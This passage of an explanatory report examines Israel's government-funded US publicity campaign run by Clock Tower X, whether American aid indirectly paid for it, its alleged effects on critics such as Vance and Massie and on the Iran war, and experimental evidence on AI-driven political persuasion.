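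Nobody prominent seems to have accused Vance of echoing Iran. Tobin instead compared him to Barack Obama, and Vance told Rogan that people accused him of taking orders from Qatar and from Carlson. He could have answered a charge of echoing Iran by saying that he spoke before Araghchi posted, blamed Tehran for the renewed fighting, and rejected Iran's central claim about how the war began. Iranian state media, for their part, were quoting Vance within days.

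Vance had made a similar accusation himself. On Megyn Kelly's radio show on 16 June, he asked why the radio host Mark Levin and the columnist Marc Thiessen believed "Iranian propaganda only about one thing, the peace deal", according to Media Matters' *Vice President JD Vance accuses Mark Levin and Marc Thiessen* (2026). He meant that they were judging the memorandum by what Iranians said was in it. But Thiessen had called the deal a disaster only on the condition that the leaked terms were accurate.

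### Vance and Jewish Republicans

Netanyahu raised the accusation with Vance in person at the end of July. On Monday 31 August, Vance addressed the Republicans it had upset most, at a Republican Jewish Coalition event in Las Vegas that was closed to the press. Before the speech, Terry Platt, a member from New York, said, "We're confused about his true sentiments" (Beaumont, 2026, *Vance will address Republican Jewish Coalition amid lingering tension over Israel*). Bruce Pearl, a basketball coach and prominent conservative supporter of Israel, had already said he would support Vance only if Vance rejected Carlson.

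Two people familiar with the speech described it to Axios. Vance called Israel "extremely important to America's national security" and condemned antisemitism, some of which he blamed on immigrants. He also said the United States had a deeper cultural harmony with Israel and Britain than with its other allies. This was warmer than his July remarks about a normal country but did not directly contradict them, since he had also used Britain as a comparison then. During the questions he said Republicans should argue Israel's case to podcasters who criticise it. He defended Rogan and condemned Nick Fuentes, a Holocaust denier, but did not discuss his friendship with Carlson. Axios did not report him repeating or withdrawing his accusation about the Israeli campaign.

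The audience liked the speech, but calls for Vance to disavow Carlson grew louder afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Despite Republican Jewish Coalition praise, Vance draws calls to publicly disavow Tucker*. By then the argument was mainly about Carlson and the 2028 election, and Parscale no longer featured in it. In late October, Talcott's *Republicans race to avoid a civil war over Israel* (2026) still described keeping the peace between the party's hawks and its restive right wing as an early challenge for Vance.

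### Other governments

No government apart from Iran's appears to have made an official statement about Araghchi's post. Governments seldom reply formally to a four-sentence post about two other countries, and several had reasons to stay out of it. Qatar's defence ministry announced the same morning that its forces had stopped an Iranian missile attack. Pakistan hoped to go on mediating between Iran and the United States.

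State-owned media covered the post quickly, but their coverage does not by itself show official support. Turkey's Anadolu Ajansı said in its headline that Israel was using Americans' own dollars to silence opponents in the United States, while the headline from Iran's Press TV did not mention the money. Anadolu also described Parscale's operation as secret, although he had registered it. It attributed the accusations to Araghchi and quoted no Turkish official.

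The Arabic service of the Russian state agency Sputnik reported on Araghchi's post two and a half hours after it appeared. In its headline, the service wrote that he predicted Israel's influence in America would soon be exposed, which is more specific than his "It will all soon unravel". It translated his "unwinnable war of choice" as a voluntary and futile war. Neither this report nor the one from RT's Spanish service cites anyone who speaks for Russia's government, though the government might well agree with him.

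## Did American taxpayers pay for it?

American taxpayers did not pay for it directly, as far as published documents show. Israel paid for Parscale's campaign out of its own budget, and American aid to Israel goes to weapons and missile defence. But the $3.8 billion a year that Israel gets towards its weapons leaves it more of its own money for other things, so Araghchi may have a point that taxpayers paid indirectly.

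### From Israel's budget to Clock Tower X

Israel's parliament votes the money for hasbara as part of the annual state budget, and the Foreign Ministry spends it. The record $150 million (NIS 545 million) for 2025 came on top of the ministry's existing funding. It was more than 20 times what such efforts had received before, according to *Israel has spent millions trying win hearts and minds abroad*, an article by the Jewish news agency JTA. Foreign Minister Sa'ar argued that Israel had to campaign among foreign voters as well as their leaders because public opinion in democracies "influences elected officials", The Times of Israel reported. The same budget raised Israelis' taxes and cut public services deeply to cover the cost of the war in Gaza.

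Sa'ar and the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, agreed on NIS 2.35 billion for hasbara in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Smotrich, Sa'ar approve NIS 2.35 billion in hasbara budget*. The New Arab's *Israel to quadruple hasbara spend in bid to salvage international reputation* (2025) converts this to $729 million. Israeli lawmakers passed the budget containing it in the spring (JTA, 2026). The allocation grew nearly fivefold in dollars but only 4.3-fold in shekels because the shekel had risen against the dollar.

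Parscale's monthly fee tripled in April 2026, around the time the larger budget passed. His whole contract is worth about 6 percent of that year's hasbara money, so the ministry did not need other funds to pay him.

The money first appears in the FARA filings when Havas pays Clock Tower X. The Intercept described it as Israeli government money. The earlier step, from the ministry to Havas, is partly an inference. It is a safe one because, according to the filings, Havas was acting for Israel, and Parscale's contact at the ministry was its chief of staff.

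### What American aid may buy

The United States gives Israel military aid under a ten-year agreement that the Obama administration signed in September 2016. It promises $38 billion over fiscal years 2019 to 2028. Of each year's $3.8 billion, $3.3 billion comes through Foreign Military Financing, a State Department programme of grants for buying American arms. The other $500 million comes from the Pentagon's budget for missile defence projects with joint American and Israeli elements, such as Iron Dome. The agreement is a political commitment, not a treaty, so Congress has to approve the money every year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025).

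Recipients usually have to spend the grants on American defence products and services, according to Jewish Insider (2026). Clock Tower X is an American firm, but the defence requirement excludes it because a text message from "Friends for Peace" is neither a weapon nor a military service on any ordinary reading.

Israel has some privileges that most other recipients lack. It may spend part of the grant on arms from its own manufacturers. That share came to $450.3 million in fiscal 2025 and is due to end in fiscal 2028. Israel also receives the regular grant in a lump sum early in the fiscal year, in an interest-bearing Federal Reserve account.

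That interest seems to be the least restricted part of the arrangement. In the past Israel used it to pay down debts to the US government, among other things, but by September 2024 it had no such debts left. Israel is not allowed to spend the interest on arms made in Israel. Nobody has produced evidence that American aid money went to Parscale, though the interest might be the first place to look for it.

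US aid to Israel was much larger during the war in Gaza. In April 2024 Congress added $3.5 billion in Foreign Military Financing and $5.2 billion for missile and laser defence, bringing that fiscal year's total to $12.5 billion. *Trump Says $3.8 Billion Aid Program for Israel Will End This Year* (Rainey, 2026) cites an estimate by Brown University's Costs of War project of at least $21.7 billion in the two years after October 2023. The Congressional Research Service's figures for fiscal 2024 and 2025 add up to only $16.3 billion, so the two totals evidently cover different things, though neither includes publicity.

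US military aid to Israel for fiscal 2026 is about $4 billion, made up of the usual $3.8 billion and $202 million for other joint defence programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* (2026).

Hasbara spending first jumped in 2025, even though American aid fell by more than two thirds between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. The comparison is not exact, because some of the wartime aid remained available into 2025. Still, it looks as though alarm about Israel's reputation drove the increase, rather than a windfall from Washington.

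### How aid can free other money

Araghchi's July claim depends on money being fungible, or interchangeable. A grant for one purpose can free the recipient's own money for something else. If an aunt pays a student's rent, the student can spend the money set aside for rent on concert tickets. In a sense the aunt has paid for the tickets, even though her money went to the landlord.

This works only if the student would otherwise have paid the rent. Likewise, American aid frees Israeli money only to the extent that Israel would have bought the same arms itself. If a grant pays for an aircraft that Israel would not otherwise have bought, Israel gains the aircraft but has no extra cash.

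If half of the $3.8 billion in aid replaces Israel's own spending, it frees $1.9 billion a year, and Parscale's $45 million contract equals about 2.4 percent of that. Half is only an illustration, but Araghchi's argument would hold at a much lower figure. If just 1.2 percent of the aid replaced Israeli spending, it would free enough money to cover the contract, and 19 percent would cover the whole hasbara budget for 2026.

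The true share is probably well above 1.2 percent. Netanyahu says Israel has "come of age" and wants to phase the aid out. In June The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) revealed that he had written a letter supporting a resolution under which Israel would pay for its American weapons itself. If he means it, much of the aid is now replacing money that Israel could and would spend. For example, an Israeli defence analyst quoted by the Congressional Research Service said Israel had long avoided making certain munitions at home because it was "cheaper to buy them with the money allocated to Israel by the U.S."

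Some of the aid probably adds to Israeli spending rather than replacing it, though. The aid equals about a ninth of Israel's 2026 defence budget, which the cabinet set at NIS 112 billion ($34.6 billion), according to The Jerusalem Post. Most of a defence budget goes on things other than buying arms, and an analysis published by the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS put the aid at almost 40 to 50 percent of arms purchases. Without the aid, Israel would presumably buy some equipment later or not at all. It once dropped a planned purchase of American V-22 aircraft because of the cost.

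American aid very likely left Israel with enough spare money to hire Parscale, but that doesn't mean Israel spent the spare money on him. The same $1.9 billion could have "paid for" hospitals, roads or lower taxes, and it can't have paid for all of them, because Israel's state budget is about $204 billion.

A better approach is to ask what Israel would have cut without the aid. In October 2026 the government took 4.9 percent from each ministry to raise NIS 2.5 billion for urgent arms purchases, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli gov't approves NIS 2.5 billion for defense, slashing ministry budgets*, so money does move from civilian ministries to weapons. Replacing $1.9 billion of American aid in the same way would take about NIS 6 billion, or cuts of around 12 percent. If publicity were cut at the same rate, Parscale's contract would lose about $5.5 million.

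This is a crude estimate, and the real figure could be zero. Netanyahu treats hasbara as part of the war effort, so without the aid ministers might have protected it and cut something else. Spreading the aid evenly over the entire state budget gives a still smaller estimate, under $900,000 of the contract. None of these methods makes American taxpayers the main source of the money unless one assumes that hasbara would have been cut first.

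### The case for and against counting it as American money

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has come closest to Araghchi's reasoning. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he explained his vote to end the aid by saying that Israel "has used tax dollars to detain Americans like me". Khanna was not discussing Parscale, but under his reasoning American taxpayers are responsible for what the Israeli government does, not only for the American goods it buys with the aid, and that would include the campaign.

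This view is strong because Congress can't solve the problem by restricting how the grants are spent. Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat, has sponsored a bill for nine years to ensure that "not one penny of taxpayer dollars" is spent on violating the human rights of Palestinian children, as she wrote in *Congresswoman McCollum Votes Present on Massie Amendment* (2026). Such a bill can control what the grants buy, but not what Israel does with the money they save it. Critics of Iran use the same logic to oppose sanctions relief, even relief restricted to food and medicine, though Araghchi would presumably not accept it in that case.

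Supporters of the aid usually reply that the money comes back to America. Mario Diaz-Balart, the Florida Republican who chairs the House subcommittee in charge of the money, said in July that Israel spends "the overwhelming majority of this funding" on American-made weapons, which he argued helps American industry and the economy. Dana Stroul, research director at The Washington Institute, also writes in the think tank's *Graduating Israel from U.S. Military Aid* (2026) that one benefit of the aid is that much of it returns to the American economy.

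This is a good answer to the literal charge, because money paid to an aircraft manufacturer has not gone to a texting firm. But it doesn't answer the looser charge, because Israel still saves the price of the aircraft, wherever the factory is, and can spend that money on other things.

The better objection is that Israel didn't need American aid to pay for the campaign. Parscale's contract amounts to about 0.02 percent of Israel's annual state budget. Suzan DelBene, a Democrat from Washington state, wants Americans to stop "subsidizing" Netanyahu's conduct of his wars and cites his own statement that Israel can finance its military. If it can do that, it can certainly pay for a publicity contract. Israel's wealth therefore supports both sides of this argument, because it makes it more likely that American aid frees up Israeli money and also more likely that the campaign would have gone ahead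 without aid.

### The House vote of 15 July

Two days before Araghchi's post, the House of Representatives voted on the aid when it considered Thomas Massie's amendment to the State Department's spending bill for fiscal 2027. According to the text in *Members on the Record re* (2026), from the Foundation for Middle East Peace, the amendment barred the use of any money in the bill for Israel and cut Foreign Military Financing by $3.3 billion. It would not have affected the $500 million for missile defence, which comes from the Pentagon's budget.

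The House rejected the amendment by 314 votes to 104. Nine members were absent and ten, all Democrats, voted present. Massie was the only Republican in favour, while 103 Democrats voted for it and 98 against, according to Roll Call (2026).

The vote is an imperfect measure of opinion on military aid because the first part of the amendment was so broad. Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, voted no partly because she feared that the Trump administration would use it to cut peace-building programmes and embassy operations. But she also said that Israel could buy advanced weapons without American support and that the next agreement should reflect this. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, opposed the amendment but did not press his members to join him, and he called for "urgent change" in the relationship with Israel, according to the Arab Center Washington DC. Quite a few Democrats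 therefore opposed Massie's amendment more because of its wording than because they supported the present level of aid.

AIPAC, the best-known pro-Israel lobby, defended the money itself. In *House Approves Major Pro-Israel Funding Provisions; Rejects Massie's Amendment* (2026), it called the money "lifesaving security assistance" and said that the 103 Democrats had voted to weaken America and its ally.

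Members mostly cited Gaza, the war with Iran and the drafting of the amendment as their reasons, and rarely mentioned publicity contracts. Under the amendment, Israel could still have paid Parscale, but it would have had to pay for American weapons itself, and Israeli ministers would have had to decide what to give up to do so.

### Trump's promise to end the aid

They may face that decision anyway. On 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, Trump said on *Fox & Friends* that he and Netanyahu had agreed months earlier to stop the payments by the end of the year. He said the Israelis were "fine with it" because they had become "a very successful country". He also complained that the left was using the $4 billion "as a signal of unfairness". This suggests the resentment Araghchi had appealed to in July also worried the White House. Netanyahu had spoken of ending the aid over about a decade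 (Cook, 2026, *Donald Trump announces end to Israel payments as Americans head to polls*, Newsweek).

US military aid to Israel may not end that quickly. Within a week, i24NEWS's *US military aid to Israel set to be halved in 2028* (2026) cited a Ynet report that the two governments were still negotiating a gradual reduction, under which aid would fall by half in 2028 and stop in 2033. *US, Israel in Talks To Extend Military Aid Through 2033* (DeCamp, 2026), published by the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, pointed out that this would extend the aid five years beyond the current agreement. It would also increase American funding for Israeli missile development. Congress decides on the money in either case.

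If the grants do stop, Israel's hasbara budgets in the following years will be a test of the fungibility argument. If Israel keeps spending hundreds of millions of dollars on publicity while paying for its own aircraft, it will be hard to argue that it needed American aid to afford the publicity.

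## Did the campaign silence critics or prolong the war?

No published evidence shows that Clock Tower X stopped any American from criticising Israel. The evidence that it helped to prolong the war is slightly better, but it consists only of inferences that a few unnamed officials drew from some similar posts.

Araghchi's word "silence" could mean several things. A government that tries to win over a critic's audience leaves the critic free to answer. Attacks on a critic's reputation make speaking out riskier, and funding a rival candidate can unseat a politician. But people usually stop speaking only when they are banned, threatened or sacked, or made to fear that they will be.

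### What Clock Tower X published about critics

The contract tasks that reporters have quoted all aim to persuade the public. Even the "audience segmentation" deals with groups such as "Gen Z and other key U.S. demographic groups", according to Responsible Statecraft, and none of the quoted tasks mentions individual opponents. This is only weak evidence that the campaign did not target critics, since a client who wanted them intimidated would be unlikely to say so in a public filing.

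Some of the finished material does attack critics. A page from the website Cognitura that Clock Tower X filed in May calls CodePink, an American anti-war group, an example of a "red-green-red alliance" of environmentalists, Islamists and the far left. It also ties the group to Neville Roy Singham, a Shanghai-based businessman, and accuses his networks of funding "anti-American" activism. The page relies heavily on Fox News reports and acknowledges that such claims are controversial. Another page, on Fact Signal, accuses advocacy groups and news organisations of spreading claims of famine in Gaza before they had the data.

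Drop Site News found an article from the same campaign asserting that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. Another cast doubt on the Israeli military's killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl.

The filed pages are the clearest attacks on critics that anyone can tie to the Israeli government, because they carry a notice that Clock Tower X distributes them on the government's behalf. They could damage a critic's reputation, particularly if a chatbot repeated them without the notice. But CodePink can still respond, and few people visit the sites.

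Conservative critics spoke out in the first week of the war, and New Lines Magazine's *Epic Fury in the MAGA-verse Over Iran* (2026) collected their reactions. The broadcaster Megyn Kelly said, "This war is clearly Israel's war," and Marjorie Taylor Greene called it a "pointless foreign war" on Israel's behalf. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted more than a dozen conservative influencers who criticised the war at least some of the time, though only a few firmly opposed it. A.J. Bauer, a journalism professor, told the paper that influencers were weighing their own beliefs, their loyalty to Trump and the risk that the war would become unpopular with his voters. If some of them held back, loyalty to Trump may explain it better than anything Israel did.

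### The attacks on Vance

The Washington Examiner quoted Vance telling Rogan about a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" to derail the negotiations. ScheerPost reported that he also alleged that people connected to Israel were leaking to reporters and coordinating social media attacks on him.

Vance was facing a lot of hostility. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Knives are out for Vance in the GOP* describes posts that called him "unfit" for office because of his efforts to make peace with Iran, many of them using the slogan "Never Vance". It cites a Washington Post analysis of conservative influencers' posts on X, which found that criticism of him spiked immediately after the Rogan interview.

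The spike came because pro-Israel conservatives were angry that Vance had just told a huge audience in an interview that Israelis were paying people to attack him. Posts written after the interview also can't be the ones he complained about in it.

Still, some of the activity looked odd. Several users who promised to support Secretary of State Marco Rubio over Vance in 2028 had profiles that strongly suggested they lived abroad and were not American voters. Jon Schweppe, a Vance supporter who had worked in the Trump administration, posted a chart showing that Vance's popularity among Republicans had held steady despite an "anti-Vance op". Dozens of accounts that did not follow Schweppe replied with attacks on Vance, even though no large account had shared the post.

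A close ally of Vance called the barrage "totally inauthentic and probably coordinated to a certain extent". That may be partly right, but the Post's analysis showed when criticism rose, which is little evidence of who organised it and no evidence of who paid. An account based abroad, in Israel or elsewhere, could belong to a paid operator or to someone posting in their spare time. Nobody quoted in the article links these accounts to Clock Tower X.

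An earlier incident, in March, followed a difficult telephone call between Vance and Netanyahu. The next day a right-wing Israeli newspaper owned by Miriam Adelson, a major Republican donor, reported that Vance had yelled at Netanyahu about settler violence against Palestinians in the West Bank. American and Israeli sources told Axios that the story was wrong, and Vance's advisers suspected that the Israeli side had leaked it. An Israeli official denied this and said Netanyahu's office had told reporters the story was false. If the advisers were right, people close to the Israeli government attacked Vance's reputation without needing influencers or artificial intelligence.

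The attacks did not quieten Vance or obviously hurt him with Republican voters. He still led polls for the 2028 nomination and was about as popular in the party as Trump. His team thought hostility from the Republican establishment might help him in a primary. The close ally also took Vance's steady ratings as a sign that the criticism was not genuine. That argument is weak, because a small group of sincere critics can post a great deal online without changing a national poll.

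### Thomas Massie's defeat

Criticising Israel more plausibly hurt Massie's career than Vance's. On 19 May 2026 the Kentucky congressman lost his Republican primary to Ed Gallrein, a former Navy SEAL, by 54.9 percent to 45.1, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Massie, who was in his seventh term, had opposed aid to Israel and had become a major critic of the war with Iran, supporting several votes to limit the president's war powers.

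According to the progressive news site Truthout, the two sides spent about $33 million on political advertising in the race, the most that the tracking firm AdImpact had ever recorded for a primary of this kind. Groups aligned with Trump or Israel spent around $19 million of that to support Gallrein.

Estimates differ on how much of the money was pro-Israel. The Intercept's *Thomas Massie Loses His Seat in a Win for Trump* (2026) attributes more than $15.8 million to AIPAC's super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) and two other groups with pro-Israel donors. Al-Monitor gives $9 million for pro-Israel groups. The Intercept's figure is probably higher because it includes groups that have pro-Israel donors but also had other reasons to oppose Massie.

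Massie put the share at 95 percent or more. He told Tucker Carlson that the money came from "the Israeli lobby" and named AIPAC, the Republican Jewish Coalition, Christians United for Israel and the billionaires Miriam Adelson, Paul Singer and John Paulson, according to an article that Spill reposted. The Intercept's total would be about 83 percent of the $19 million, and Al-Monitor's about 47 percent. His figure is too high by either total, though pro-Israel money was clearly a large part of the effort against him.

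The groups and people he named are American. US law bars foreign governments from spending money on American elections, and none of these reports describes Israeli government money in the race or Israeli officials directing it. Massie blurred the difference between these American groups and the Israeli government in July, when he told the Washington Examiner that "Israel is paying for influencers" to go after anyone who threatened its subsidies, and that he had faced "millions of dollars in an online influence campaign". The Israeli government pays for publicity in the United States, and American groups spent millions to defeat him, but no published filing or report shows that Clock Tower X worked on the Kentucky primary.

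Trump had at least as much to do with the result. He asked Gallrein to run, held a rally for him in March and released a video attacking Massie in the last week, according to Michigan Public's *Endorsed by Trump, Ed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie* (2026). Responsible Statecraft noted that Massie had angered Trump over the war, but also by opposing a $2.2 trillion COVID spending bill and helping to pass the law that opened the Epstein files. Al-Monitor also mentions an alleged hush money scandal. In the same primary season, Trump's supporters defeated a US senator from Louisiana who had voted to convict him at his second impeachment trial, and all but one of a group of Indiana state senators who had blocked his redistricting plan. Those quarrels were not about Israel, so Trump could unseat a Republican without AIPAC.

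AIPAC took some of the credit. It congratulated Gallrein on "defeating anti-Israel incumbent Thomas Massie" and said its supporters were proud to "help defeat those who work to undermine" the alliance, according to JNS's *Trump-backed former Navy SEAL beats Massie in Kentucky Republican primary*. Matt Brooks, head of the Republican Jewish Coalition, presented the result as a warning to Republicans who "turn their back on the MAGA agenda".

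Massie kept speaking out after losing the primary. He joked in his concession speech that it had taken him a while to find Gallrein "in Tel Aviv", Fortune (2026) reported. Two months later he proposed ending the aid to Israel. OPB's *Takeaways from Tuesday's primaries* (2026) noted that he would stay in Congress until January and, with no Republican primary ahead of him, was freer than ever to antagonise Trump.

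The stronger argument for calling this silencing is that other Republicans who saw Massie lose might decide that voting against Israel isn't worth the trouble. AIPAC's statement reads like a warning, and Massie was the only Republican to vote for his amendment in July. But many Republicans sincerely support the aid, and others fear Trump more than AIPAC, so the vote doesn't show how many feared pro-Israel donors. If some did, they were frightened by Americans' legal election spending. That would be grounds for a serious complaint about American campaign finance, but Araghchi's complaint is that Israel uses US taxpayers' money to silence critics.

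### Israel's part in the decision for war

Israel hired Clock Tower X more than five months before the war, so the campaign could have helped prepare public opinion for one. But the pro-war articles that Shaw and the Washington Examiner found on the campaign's websites defended a war the United States was already fighting.

Netanyahu's conversations with Trump are much better evidence of Israeli influence on the decision. "Before the war, Bibi [Netanyahu] really sold it to the president as being easy," an American source told Axios in March, adding that Netanyahu had made regime change sound much more likely than it was. Vance later complained to Netanyahu, mainly about the forecast that a popular uprising would topple the Iranian government.

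New Lines Magazine went further, writing on 5 March that Monday's revelations had shown that Israel "drove" the American decision to join the operation. The article is mainly about the anger this caused among Trump's supporters and does not set out the evidence.

Vance disagreed, telling Rogan that Trump would have gone to war without Israeli influence. He was in a good position to know, since he had chaired several National Security Council meetings on military options before the war and had raised doubts about its length, its purpose and its effect on American munitions stocks. He also had a reason to protect Trump, because he hopes to succeed him and could hardly say that a foreign leader had fooled him. But his denial deserves some weight, because in the same interview he accused Israelis of manipulating Americans, and blaming them for the whole war would have strengthened that accusation.

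The two accounts are compatible. Trump may have wanted to stop Iran's nuclear programme for his own reasons and still have chosen war partly because Netanyahu told him it would be easy. Even then, nobody can say whether Trump would have held back without Israeli persuasion.

Araghchi's phrase "Israeli Campaign" could include a prime minister's private lobbying. But the article he attached was about Parscale, and no report places Parscale, his websites or his influencers in the discussions that led to the war.

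### The posts against the June memorandum

The allegation that Parscale's campaign helped to prolong the war begins with a senior American official who noticed MAGA influencers posting nearly identical criticisms of the June memorandum. The official reviewed the posts and concluded that they appeared coordinated and not entirely spontaneous, according to Ynet's account of the TIME article. An intelligence official told the magazine that the campaign was unusual because it targeted the president's own base, whereas foreign influence efforts usually target swing voters or the general public.

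There were good reasons to suspect Parscale. The Israeli government disliked the agreement, and a paid network that sends out suggested wording in group chats, like the one TIME described, could easily produce nearly identical posts.

Ordinary politics could also explain the similar posts. On the day of the signing, Axios described a "furious rebellion" by Republican hawks, who saw American concessions as a betrayal of Israel and demanded to see the text. People in a political movement often copy one another's phrases, and advocacy groups circulate talking points to unpaid supporters. Neither Ynet nor Common Dreams, which quoted the TIME article at length, reproduces any of the posts, so their readers cannot judge how similar they were. Calling a deal a "surrender" in two posts is weak evidence of coordination, but it would be hard to explain by chance if both contained the same unusual sentence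 with the same typing mistake.

If someone coordinated the posts, it could have been Parscale, another Israeli contractor, or an American group with no foreign money. Parscale told TIME that he had never paid for, organised or joined "any effort to undermine President Trump", and said his denial covered the memorandum. He also told the Washington Examiner that there was not "a single shred of evidence" that he had acted against the administration.

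That is an overstatement, since the similar posts and the accounts of the group chats are evidence, if only circumstantial. But his denial and the official's observation could both be accurate. An influencer whom Israel paid in the spring to write about antisemitism might have attacked the memorandum in June without being paid to, because he hated it.

The group chats could settle much of this. If someone sent a message after 17 June with wording against the memorandum, and influencers used that wording in posts and were paid for them, that would nearly prove the charge against whoever ran the chat. To show that Israel ordered it, investigators would also need an instruction or approval from Havas or an Israeli official. Complete chat records with no mention of the memorandum would largely clear Parscale, especially if the influencers could show where else they found their wording.

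The administration could investigate, because FARA requires registered agents to keep records of their work and let the Justice Department inspect them. Those records may not cover every private chat run by a subcontractor, but inspecting them would be a good start. There is no public sign that the department has asked to see them, despite the vice president's accusation.

The campaign's labelled material is mixed. On 22 April, two weeks into the ceasefire, Clock Tower X emailed Americans a new advertisement about Iran, calling the danger "a challenge we must meet head-on". The email praised leaders who stand firm and set the terms, but did not oppose negotiations. In June, an Allyvia article included in the public filings defended Trump's memorandum. The company could have said something different in private chats, but the article supports Parscale's account.

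Some of the AI text messages also asked recipients how peace talks with Iran would affect global security, according to Ynetnews. The question is neutral, and pollsters ask similar ones. The sender's follow-up messages mattered more, and the published examples of longer conversations are mostly about Gaza and the alliance.

Proof that Israel had paid for the posts would not show that they prolonged the war. Trump's officials blamed Iran for the collapse of the truce. Hostile posts may have made it harder for Trump to show patience, and the intelligence official thought they were meant to influence him. But no official has said that they changed his mind.

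### American opinion of Israel

Americans' opinion of Israel has worsened, which is discouraging if the campaign was meant to improve it. Pew Research Center's *Negative views of Israel, Netanyahu continue to rise among Americans* reports that 60 percent of US adults had an unfavourable opinion of Israel in March 2026, up from 53 percent a year earlier and 42 percent in 2022. The share with a *very* unfavourable opinion rose from 10 to 28 percent over those four years. Pew surveyed 3,507 adults between 23 and 29 March, about a month into the war.

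Unfavourable views rose by seven points among Parscale's intended audience, the same increase as among all adults. Among Republicans and Republican-leaning people aged 18 to 49, 57 percent had an unfavourable view, up from 50 percent in 2025.

A larger survey in May asked 12,574 Americans about the Israeli government rather than the country. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative* reports that 62 percent viewed that government unfavourably, up from 59 percent in 2025 and 51 percent in 2024. Among Republicans, 28 percent of those under 30 viewed it favourably, compared with 75 percent of those 65 and over.

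These figures show that the campaign didn't reverse the decline, but they can't show that it had no effect, because we don't know how opinion would have changed that year without Clock Tower X. The unfavourable share might have reached 61 percent without the campaign, or only 59 percent if the odd text messages annoyed people. Pew's comparison also starts in the spring of 2025, several months before Israel hired Parscale, and covers further fighting in Gaza and the start of a war that most Americans disliked.

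National polls would miss a small effect anyway. The May survey has a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points, so it would not pick up a half-point improvement in opinion. It also would not show whether the campaign had changed the minds of a few people close to Trump.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people at random to persuasion or to a control group. Recent studies have done this with AI.

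*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found large effects. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in writing with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

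AI moved people by about 14 points on average compared with the control group. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8, even though they had been paid to prepare. In a later experiment, professional canvassers moved people by about 7. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised more than three times as much as canvassers.

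When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and accurate claims persuaded people no better than inaccurate ones. When it had to write at a human speed and keep its replies to about 50 words, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Parscale's campaign uses text messages, which are usually short, so Sparkfire's AI can write to millions of people at once but probably loses much of the advantage AI had in the laboratory in each conversation.

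Another difference is that the people in these experiments had agreed to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which people first "receive" a message and then "accept" it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) points out that most AI persuasion studies leave out the first step because they show everyone the message. A stranger's text about Israel often fails at that step. Responsible Statecraft found that the top comment under one of the campaign's videos said the video had come from "a scam text".

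If 2 percent of recipients held a proper conversation and it moved each of them by 10 points, the average change among everyone who got a text would be 0.2 points, far too small for Pew to detect. If that change faded as quickly as in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 0.03 points would be left by the following year. The 2 percent is hypothetical, since no one has published the real response rate. A higher rate, or repeated conversations with the same people, would make the effect larger.

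*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive in a conversation than in a single fixed message, depending on the model. This helps explain why Israel's contractors might prefer texting people to making another video. The finding doesn't show that the texts were worth about $6 million, because a video can reach people who would never answer a text from a stranger.

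Sparkfire could measure the effect of its texts by not texting a random tenth of its phone list and having an independent pollster question both groups a month later, including recipients who never replied. If it has run such a test, it has not published the results.
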